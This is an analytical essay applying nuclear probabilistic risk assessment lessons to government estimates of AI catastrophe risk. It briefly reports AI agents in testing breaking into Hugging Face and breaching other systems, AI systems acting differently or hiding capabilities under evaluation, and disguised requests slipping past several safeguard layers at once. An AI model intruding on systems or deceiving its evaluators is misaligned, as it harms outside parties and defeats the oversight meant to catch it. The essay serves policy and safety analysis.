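The case for risk assessment rests on the faults it found. A 1984 NRC review concluded that "almost every plant-specific PRA has identified design or operational deficiencies". Earlier studies had found the check-valve problem at Surry and the cooling-water weakness at Zion, and the repairs made those plants safer whether or not the overall estimates were right.

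Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2000, Lochbaum argued from the 1984 finding that if nearly every study uncovered design faults, the studies should stop assuming that none remained. Plants reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, nearly one a day. When the NRC's chairman asked in 1999 how risk assessments handled such errors, the agency's research director replied that a design failure was "a blunder" and could not be treated probabilistically.

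Lochbaum also compared plants that should have had similar results. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share the same design. Their owners' estimates of how often a flood in a particular electrical equipment room would damage the core differed by a factor of ten, and their estimates for small pipe breaks differed by a factor of 20. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a difference that large could decide whether a request passed. At the time, the NRC had neither written a standard for PRAs nor endorsed one.

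His best example is the system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into a boiling water reactor if the control rods fail. One owner put its chance of failure at 1 in 16,666. In 1998 workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan found that a severed pipe had disabled its system for at least 13 years. If 35 reactors had each run for 25 years, those 13 years alone would mean that such systems were unavailable 1.5 percent of the time, about 250 times the owner's figure. The plants differed, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The example is weaker evidence for more frequent testing, since years of routine tests had missed the break.

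A study by Idaho's national laboratory was less convincing. It examined 20 operating events and found that human performance accounted for over 90 percent of their importance on average, compared with 5 to 8 percent of the risk in PRAs. The sample consisted of events that had actually gone wrong, which can exaggerate the role of people.

Lochbaum had good reason to object to the way the NRC used these studies. Justifying fewer tests relies on the study not having missed anything important, whereas an analyst looking for weaknesses needs to be right only about the ones she finds. The NRC later endorsed an industry standard and peer reviews, which answered one of his main complaints. The number of accident precursors has also fallen since then, which is evidence against a general decline in safety but cannot show that each relaxation of requirements was harmless.

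### Executive Order 14300 and the new rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order aims to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The main changes stood as follows in late November 2026:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, an optional licensing framework for advanced reactors | In force since 29 April 2026 |
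| Microreactor licensing | Proposed 1 May 2026 |
| Reactor licensing, siting and plant changes | Proposed 1 July 2026 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed July 2026 |
| Reuse of reactor data from the Energy and Defense Departments | Final rule issued in autumn 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Final, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Due to take effect 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |

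Part 53 makes risk assessment part of a framework that can apply to any reactor technology, whereas the older rules were developed around large water-cooled plants. Its numerical targets were not settled when it took effect. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) scheduled draft guidance on risk measures and objectives for 1 October, five months after the rule took effect.

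The July proposal on reactor licensing would use risk estimates in more decisions. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that officials said it could save the NRC and industry up to $1.86 billion. Under the proposed limits described in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), owners could make a change without asking the NRC first only if it added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the large early release frequency, and the plant's totals stayed below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, respectively. An increase as large as the one in the pump example would still need the NRC's approval. At Vogtle, whose total core damage frequency with FLEX is 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, 14 changes of the maximum size would use up the remaining margin.

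Draft guidance would also define "credible" numerically, which the Atomic Energy Commission had not done. Designers would apply the traditional cautious analysis to initiating events that happen at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and more realistic methods to those between that frequency and once in a million reactor-years. They could generally ignore anything rarer. They would use the upper 95 percent confidence bound on each frequency to allow for uncertainty.

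The Advisory Committee supported the approach but suggested adding limits on consequences within each group of events. Such limits would help because a rare event can matter more than a common one if it does enough harm. Analysts could also stay below a threshold by splitting one hazard into several narrower ones. The committee warned that removing detailed requirements might introduce new weaknesses, and that the speed and breadth of the changes could create contradictions.

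### The reconsideration of radiation standards

The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the principle based on it, that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed replacing ALARA in its rules with set actions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

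The proposal leaves the basic limits for workers and the public unchanged and keeps the linear model, though National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that it narrows the model's use. Keeping the model matters for the cost-benefit test. When SOARCA used a background threshold instead, estimated cancer risks fell by a factor of up to 100. A cut that large would reduce the yearly value of Vogtle's averted dose from $135,000 to $1,350 and weaken the case for many safety measures.

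The evidence gives little support for a threshold. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear association between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the NRC told the Associated Press its limits are well below levels associated with health effects. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model in which every dose carries some risk.

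The NRC estimates that the change would save industry, state regulators and itself about $10.5 million a year. At $5,000 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,100 person-rem a year across all licensees, including hospitals and factories, would cancel the saving. Whether doses would rise that much depends on how many licensees relax their practices. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes ambiguity and does not lower safety standards.

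### Fewer outside checks

The NRC is giving risk estimates more weight while reducing some of the scrutiny they receive. In November 2026 it published a rule limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews required by law and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would lose its regular review of NRC safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask the committee for particular studies, and its chairman welcomed the change. The committee had objected to SOARCA's cut-off in the kind of research review that the rule would no longer guarantee.

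The new hearing rules set strict deadlines. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) puts licence renewals in a group that usually has a 12-month schedule. In the Indian Point renewal case, New York needed more than eight years to win its challenge to the inputs. Faster hearings would spare applicants long delays but give challengers much less time to find a wrong number in a computer model.

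The NRC also has fewer people to check the numbers itself. In the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, 357 employees left and it hired 72. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks".

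## Applying the precedent to government estimates of AI catastrophe risk

The US government has published no equivalent of the Reactor Safety Study for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, two senators proposed a programme that could produce one, and researchers outside government have started building risk models that use methods from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). These researchers face most of the problems the nuclear analysts had, and some that the nuclear analysts chose to leave out.

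### The Senate bill and other proposals

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme whose tasks would include collecting data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". The department owns the Sandia, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge laboratories, which did much of the work on reactor risk.

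The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) on request. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

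The bill's definition of an incident would make the likelihood hard to estimate. Analysts can count core melts, but the bill's "adverse AI incident" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200, which is almost certain to happen. The definition also includes "a risk of weaponization", which has no frequency because it isn't an event. The bill doesn't set a scale of harm either, so the department would have to decide which incidents count as catastrophes.

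The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker (*S. 2938*) showed no official action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, had become a cosponsor in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing attacks by AI agents on public websites (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, ruled out any committee action on AI safety before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according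 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Other proposals would also use the national laboratories, but mainly to find out what AI systems can do. The ATOMIC Act, described in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, would have the laboratories test whether the most advanced systems could reveal sensitive nuclear information or get around their own safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* covers a bill to create a shared testing programme. The test results could be used in a risk estimate, but they would not measure how often a disaster would happen or how many people it would harm.

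President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government's existing testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has $10 million a year, whereas NUREG-1150, a study of five reactors, cost $17 million in 1980s dollars. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

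### From a test score to an expected loss

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a PRA framework that follows the paths from a hazard to the harm it could cause. It acknowledges that AI systems adapt to new settings and are hard to inspect, and that an analyst must consider effects on society as well as technical failures.

Such a framework still needs probabilities. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked cybersecurity experts to derive them from results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for language models. The experts estimated how likely an attacker using a given model would be to create working malware. They thought the models of the time helped attackers slightly, and that a model able to solve all the exercises would help them meaningfully.

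*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to a set of complete attack scenarios. Its analysts first estimate the harm from each kind of attack without AI, using data gathered for the study. They then choose indicators of AI ability, including scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another security test. Experts estimate how each part of the attack would change at a given score. They use the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Language models also produce estimates. The analysts combine these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which probabilities depend on which others, and sample from it many times, much as the Reactor Safety Study sampled failure rates.

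The calculation for one scenario might look like this, with invented numbers for criminal groups that lock companies' files and demand a ransom:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
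| Chance of then locking the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$50 million** | **$216 million** | **4.3** |

The expected loss is the product of the rows above it, so it more than quadruples even though no single quantity doubles. Defenders can use a model like this to see which step matters most. Here, the number of attempts rises more than any other quantity, which suggests limiting how fast an attacker can use the AI system.

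The total is much less certain than the ranking. Suppose the estimates of the overall increases in groups, attempts, chance of success and loss could each be wrong by a factor of two either way. If the errors are unrelated, the comparable range for the total is a factor of four either way, so AI might multiply the loss by anything from 1.1 to 17. If the same experts made all four estimates and tend to err in the same direction, the factor is 16, and the range includes a reduction in the loss.

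Using language models as experts makes the process cheaper and faster, which would help a government that wanted to repeat it. But many runs of one model may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training. The December 2025 study's comparison of its human and language-model estimates is a useful check, but neither set can show whether the other is right about attacks that have not happened yet.

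### Comparison with the nuclear studies

| Part of the calculation | Nuclear studies | AI cyber-misuse model |
|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Event trees for a particular plant | Attacks selected by the analysts |
| Failure data | Component records from reactors and other industries | Data on attacks without AI, plus estimates based on test scores |
| Dependence | Shared branches in fault trees, the square-root method, coupling factors | Links in a Bayesian network, which somebody must estimate |
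| Size of harm | Release, weather and population, run through a consequence code | Estimated loss from each attack |
| Mitigation credit | All or nothing in SOARCA, a 0.3 chance of failure for FLEX at Vogtle | Must allow for safeguards that the tests may have switched off |
| Uncertainty | Sampling from ranges set by data and experts | Sampling from ranges set by data, experts and language models |
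| Outside review | Rival laboratories, standing committees and contested hearings | Advisers and reviewers thanked in the paper |

The AI researchers have taken the nuclear precedent seriously. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method behind the cyber model, thanks 20 advisers and reviewers, including Nathan Siu, who spent much of his career on PRA at the NRC. But the advisers and reviewers had no power to demand changes, and the paper notes that their help does not imply endorsement. Sandia's review of the Zion study was more like an audit, and it raised the estimated core-melt frequency sevenfold.

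Dependence may matter even more for AI than for reactors. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, lists several layers of protection for models whose developers control all access: building safety into the model, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he says that using all of them can make a model very secure.

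Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in 100. If the failures are unrelated, one request in a million gets through. But wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the filter. If each later layer fails a fifth of the time once the previous one has failed, the calculation becomes:

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004

That is one in 2,500, or 400 times the first answer. The Vogtle team used 0.2 for most common-cause failures, but there is no reason to think it is right for AI. Testers could measure the real value by recording which attacks defeat several layers at once, although the Vogtle team could not measure it for most of the equipment it studied.

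The treatment of mitigation is just as important. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and that every prominent incident of this kind has happened in training or testing. It concludes that people have read too much into these incidents.

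That objection is fair if the incident is used to measure how often commercial models misbehave, but the break-in did affect an outside company. At Vogtle, internal failures were more likely to damage the core in an hour of shutdown than in an hour at power, partly because much of the safety equipment was out for maintenance. An AI estimate that covered only finished products would leave out the equivalent period, before models are finished.

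### Differences between reactors and AI systems

The Vogtle analysts modelled the plant as it stood in 2012, and the NRC published a draft summary in 2026. The plant had changed by then but was still recognisably the same. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may be able to do things that no test of the old one covered. A test also can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one once both get nearly full marks. An estimate would therefore have to be cheap enough to repeat for each major model. The full NUREG-1150 procedure was too slow and expensive to repeat often even for reactors.

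Deliberate misuse is a more serious difference. The Reactor Safety Study found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage, and NUREG-1150, SOARCA and the Vogtle study all left it out. These studies therefore set no precedent for estimating how often someone will try to cause a disaster with AI, which is a central quantity in any misuse model. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had the one in 2,500 chance of success above, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 33 percent chance of at least one success, unless the monitoring stopped them first.

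Estimates of ransomware risk can draw on some data about attempts, because cyberattacks are common. The same method may fail for biological attacks, which are too rare to provide such data and are among the risks that could kill the most people.

AI systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. The Senate bill would count hiding a system's true capabilities as "scheming" if the system itself did it, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a separate limit for deception during evaluations. Nothing in a nuclear plant does this, and the nearest parallel is at the Big Rock Point plant, where years of routine tests failed to reveal a severed pipe. Those tests checked the wrong thing, which is also a problem for AI. Sayash Kapoor, who researches tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only an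 agent's final answer and could miss a serious mistake made in reaching it.

Finally, there is very little experience to count, and no obvious unit for counting it. A reactor-year means roughly the same thing at most plants, but a year of an AI model may involve ten users or 100 million. Counting calendar years doesn't help much either. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that the leading companies had disclosed by November 2026 involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Four years without such a disaster would rule out only rates above about three every four years, with 95 percent confidence. Even that calculation assumes a constant rate, although the systems have changed.

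Near misses provide more data. The Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. If there were 300 breaches, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a billion-dollar disaster, the method of the NRC's precursor programme would give a rate of 0.03 disasters a year. At 1 in 1,000, it would give 0.3. Oak Ridge and the nuclear industry argued about this kind of probability after the first precursor report, because the events were on record but somebody had to judge how close each had come to core damage.

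### The case for commissioning estimates now

Governments are about to make decisions that depend on these probabilities, whether or not anyone has calculated them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts, the bill would require a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill covered in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

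In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the Anthropic limit specifies the damage but not the probability. A 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $100 million, while a 1 in 10,000 chance has an expected loss of $100,000. A judge would have to decide how high a probability was enough, probably within days and with each side's experts offering a different number. The AEC was in a similar position in 1957, when WASH-740 gave it an estimated death toll but no reliable probability.

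Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

A poor estimate can also be useful, even if no one trusts its total yet. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small pipe breaks and operator error four years before Three Mile Island, and the Zion analysts and their reviewers found a fault that the owner could fix. Even the sceptics at the Breakthrough Journal want people to examine the actual paths to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind the claims, which a published model would let them do.

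A government could begin by estimating the size of the harm, which avoids guessing how often attacks will happen. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that federal officials already require insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The 1982 siting study likewise started from prescribed radioactive releases. Events after Congress released the study's peak casualty figures suggest that officials should publish the average loss beside the worst one and state that neither figure accounts for the likelihood of the attack.

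### The case for thresholds and safety cases

The alternative is to base decisions on what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* sets its limits conservatively because reliable estimates of risk do not exist, and it would not require development to stop every time a limit is breached. A developer can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Neither approach requires an estimate of how often terrorists will attack.

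A weak risk estimate can be worse than none. After Fukushima, for example, a low estimate of accident frequency undercut the NRC staff's own case for requiring filtered vents. An AI company could likewise use a low estimate to resist an expensive safeguard, with less data behind it than the NRC had.

Thresholds contain estimates too, though these are harder to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that works back from catastrophic outcomes to the threat scenarios that could cause them, and sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Setting thresholds this way requires judging which scenarios are plausible and how much help from a model is unacceptable.

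Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes them for using different baselines. If the baseline includes every model already on sale, each new one may add very little while the total risk keeps rising. The NRC dealt with this problem in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which limits both the increase in risk from a single change to a plant and, for larger increases, the plant's total risk. AI regulators could adopt the same rule only if somebody estimated the total risk from AI models.

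For now, the thresholds are a better basis than risk estimates for deciding whether a company may release a model. The nuclear studies were much better at finding weaknesses than at establishing the overall level of risk, and AI analysts have less data and a harder problem. Estimates are still worth commissioning to decide which safeguards to test, where to spend money, and whether the thresholds are set at the right level. The NRC similarly checked its core damage benchmark against the health objectives.

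### Terms for a first study

Several nuclear episodes suggest conditions that a government should attach to the work.

The body that pays for the study should not also promote the industry. The AEC did both when it commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, and it expected a reassuring answer. The White House has said its new AI task force will ensure continued US leadership in the technology, so a testing centre that reports to it would have a similar conflict of interest.

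Two groups should estimate the most disputed inputs independently. NUREG-1150 used two expert studies of earthquake hazard that disagreed widely about Surry, and using only one would not have revealed the disagreement. The final report should also print each expert's answer, because an average can hide a split among experts like the one over Peach Bottom's steel liner.

Analysts should give credit only for safeguards that are working on the date of the study, and should state the chance that each one fails. At Indian Point, the owners received credit for a modification they had postponed. Likewise, analysts should give an AI company no credit for user monitoring that it plans to start next year.

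Outsiders need access to the inputs. New York could challenge Entergy's inputs for Indian Point only because it could see them. The Senate bill provides for classified testing, with independent assessments "to the extent feasible" and reports to the companies that took part. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to misuse a model would help attackers. SOARCA excluded attacks for the same reason. But the list of scenarios, their probabilities and the amount by which safeguards are assumed to reduce the risk could usually be public.

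Companies should also have to report near misses, and the government should send the lessons to everyone running similar systems. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a planned House bill that would require incident reporting. Reports are of little use if only the regulator sees them. The lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake.
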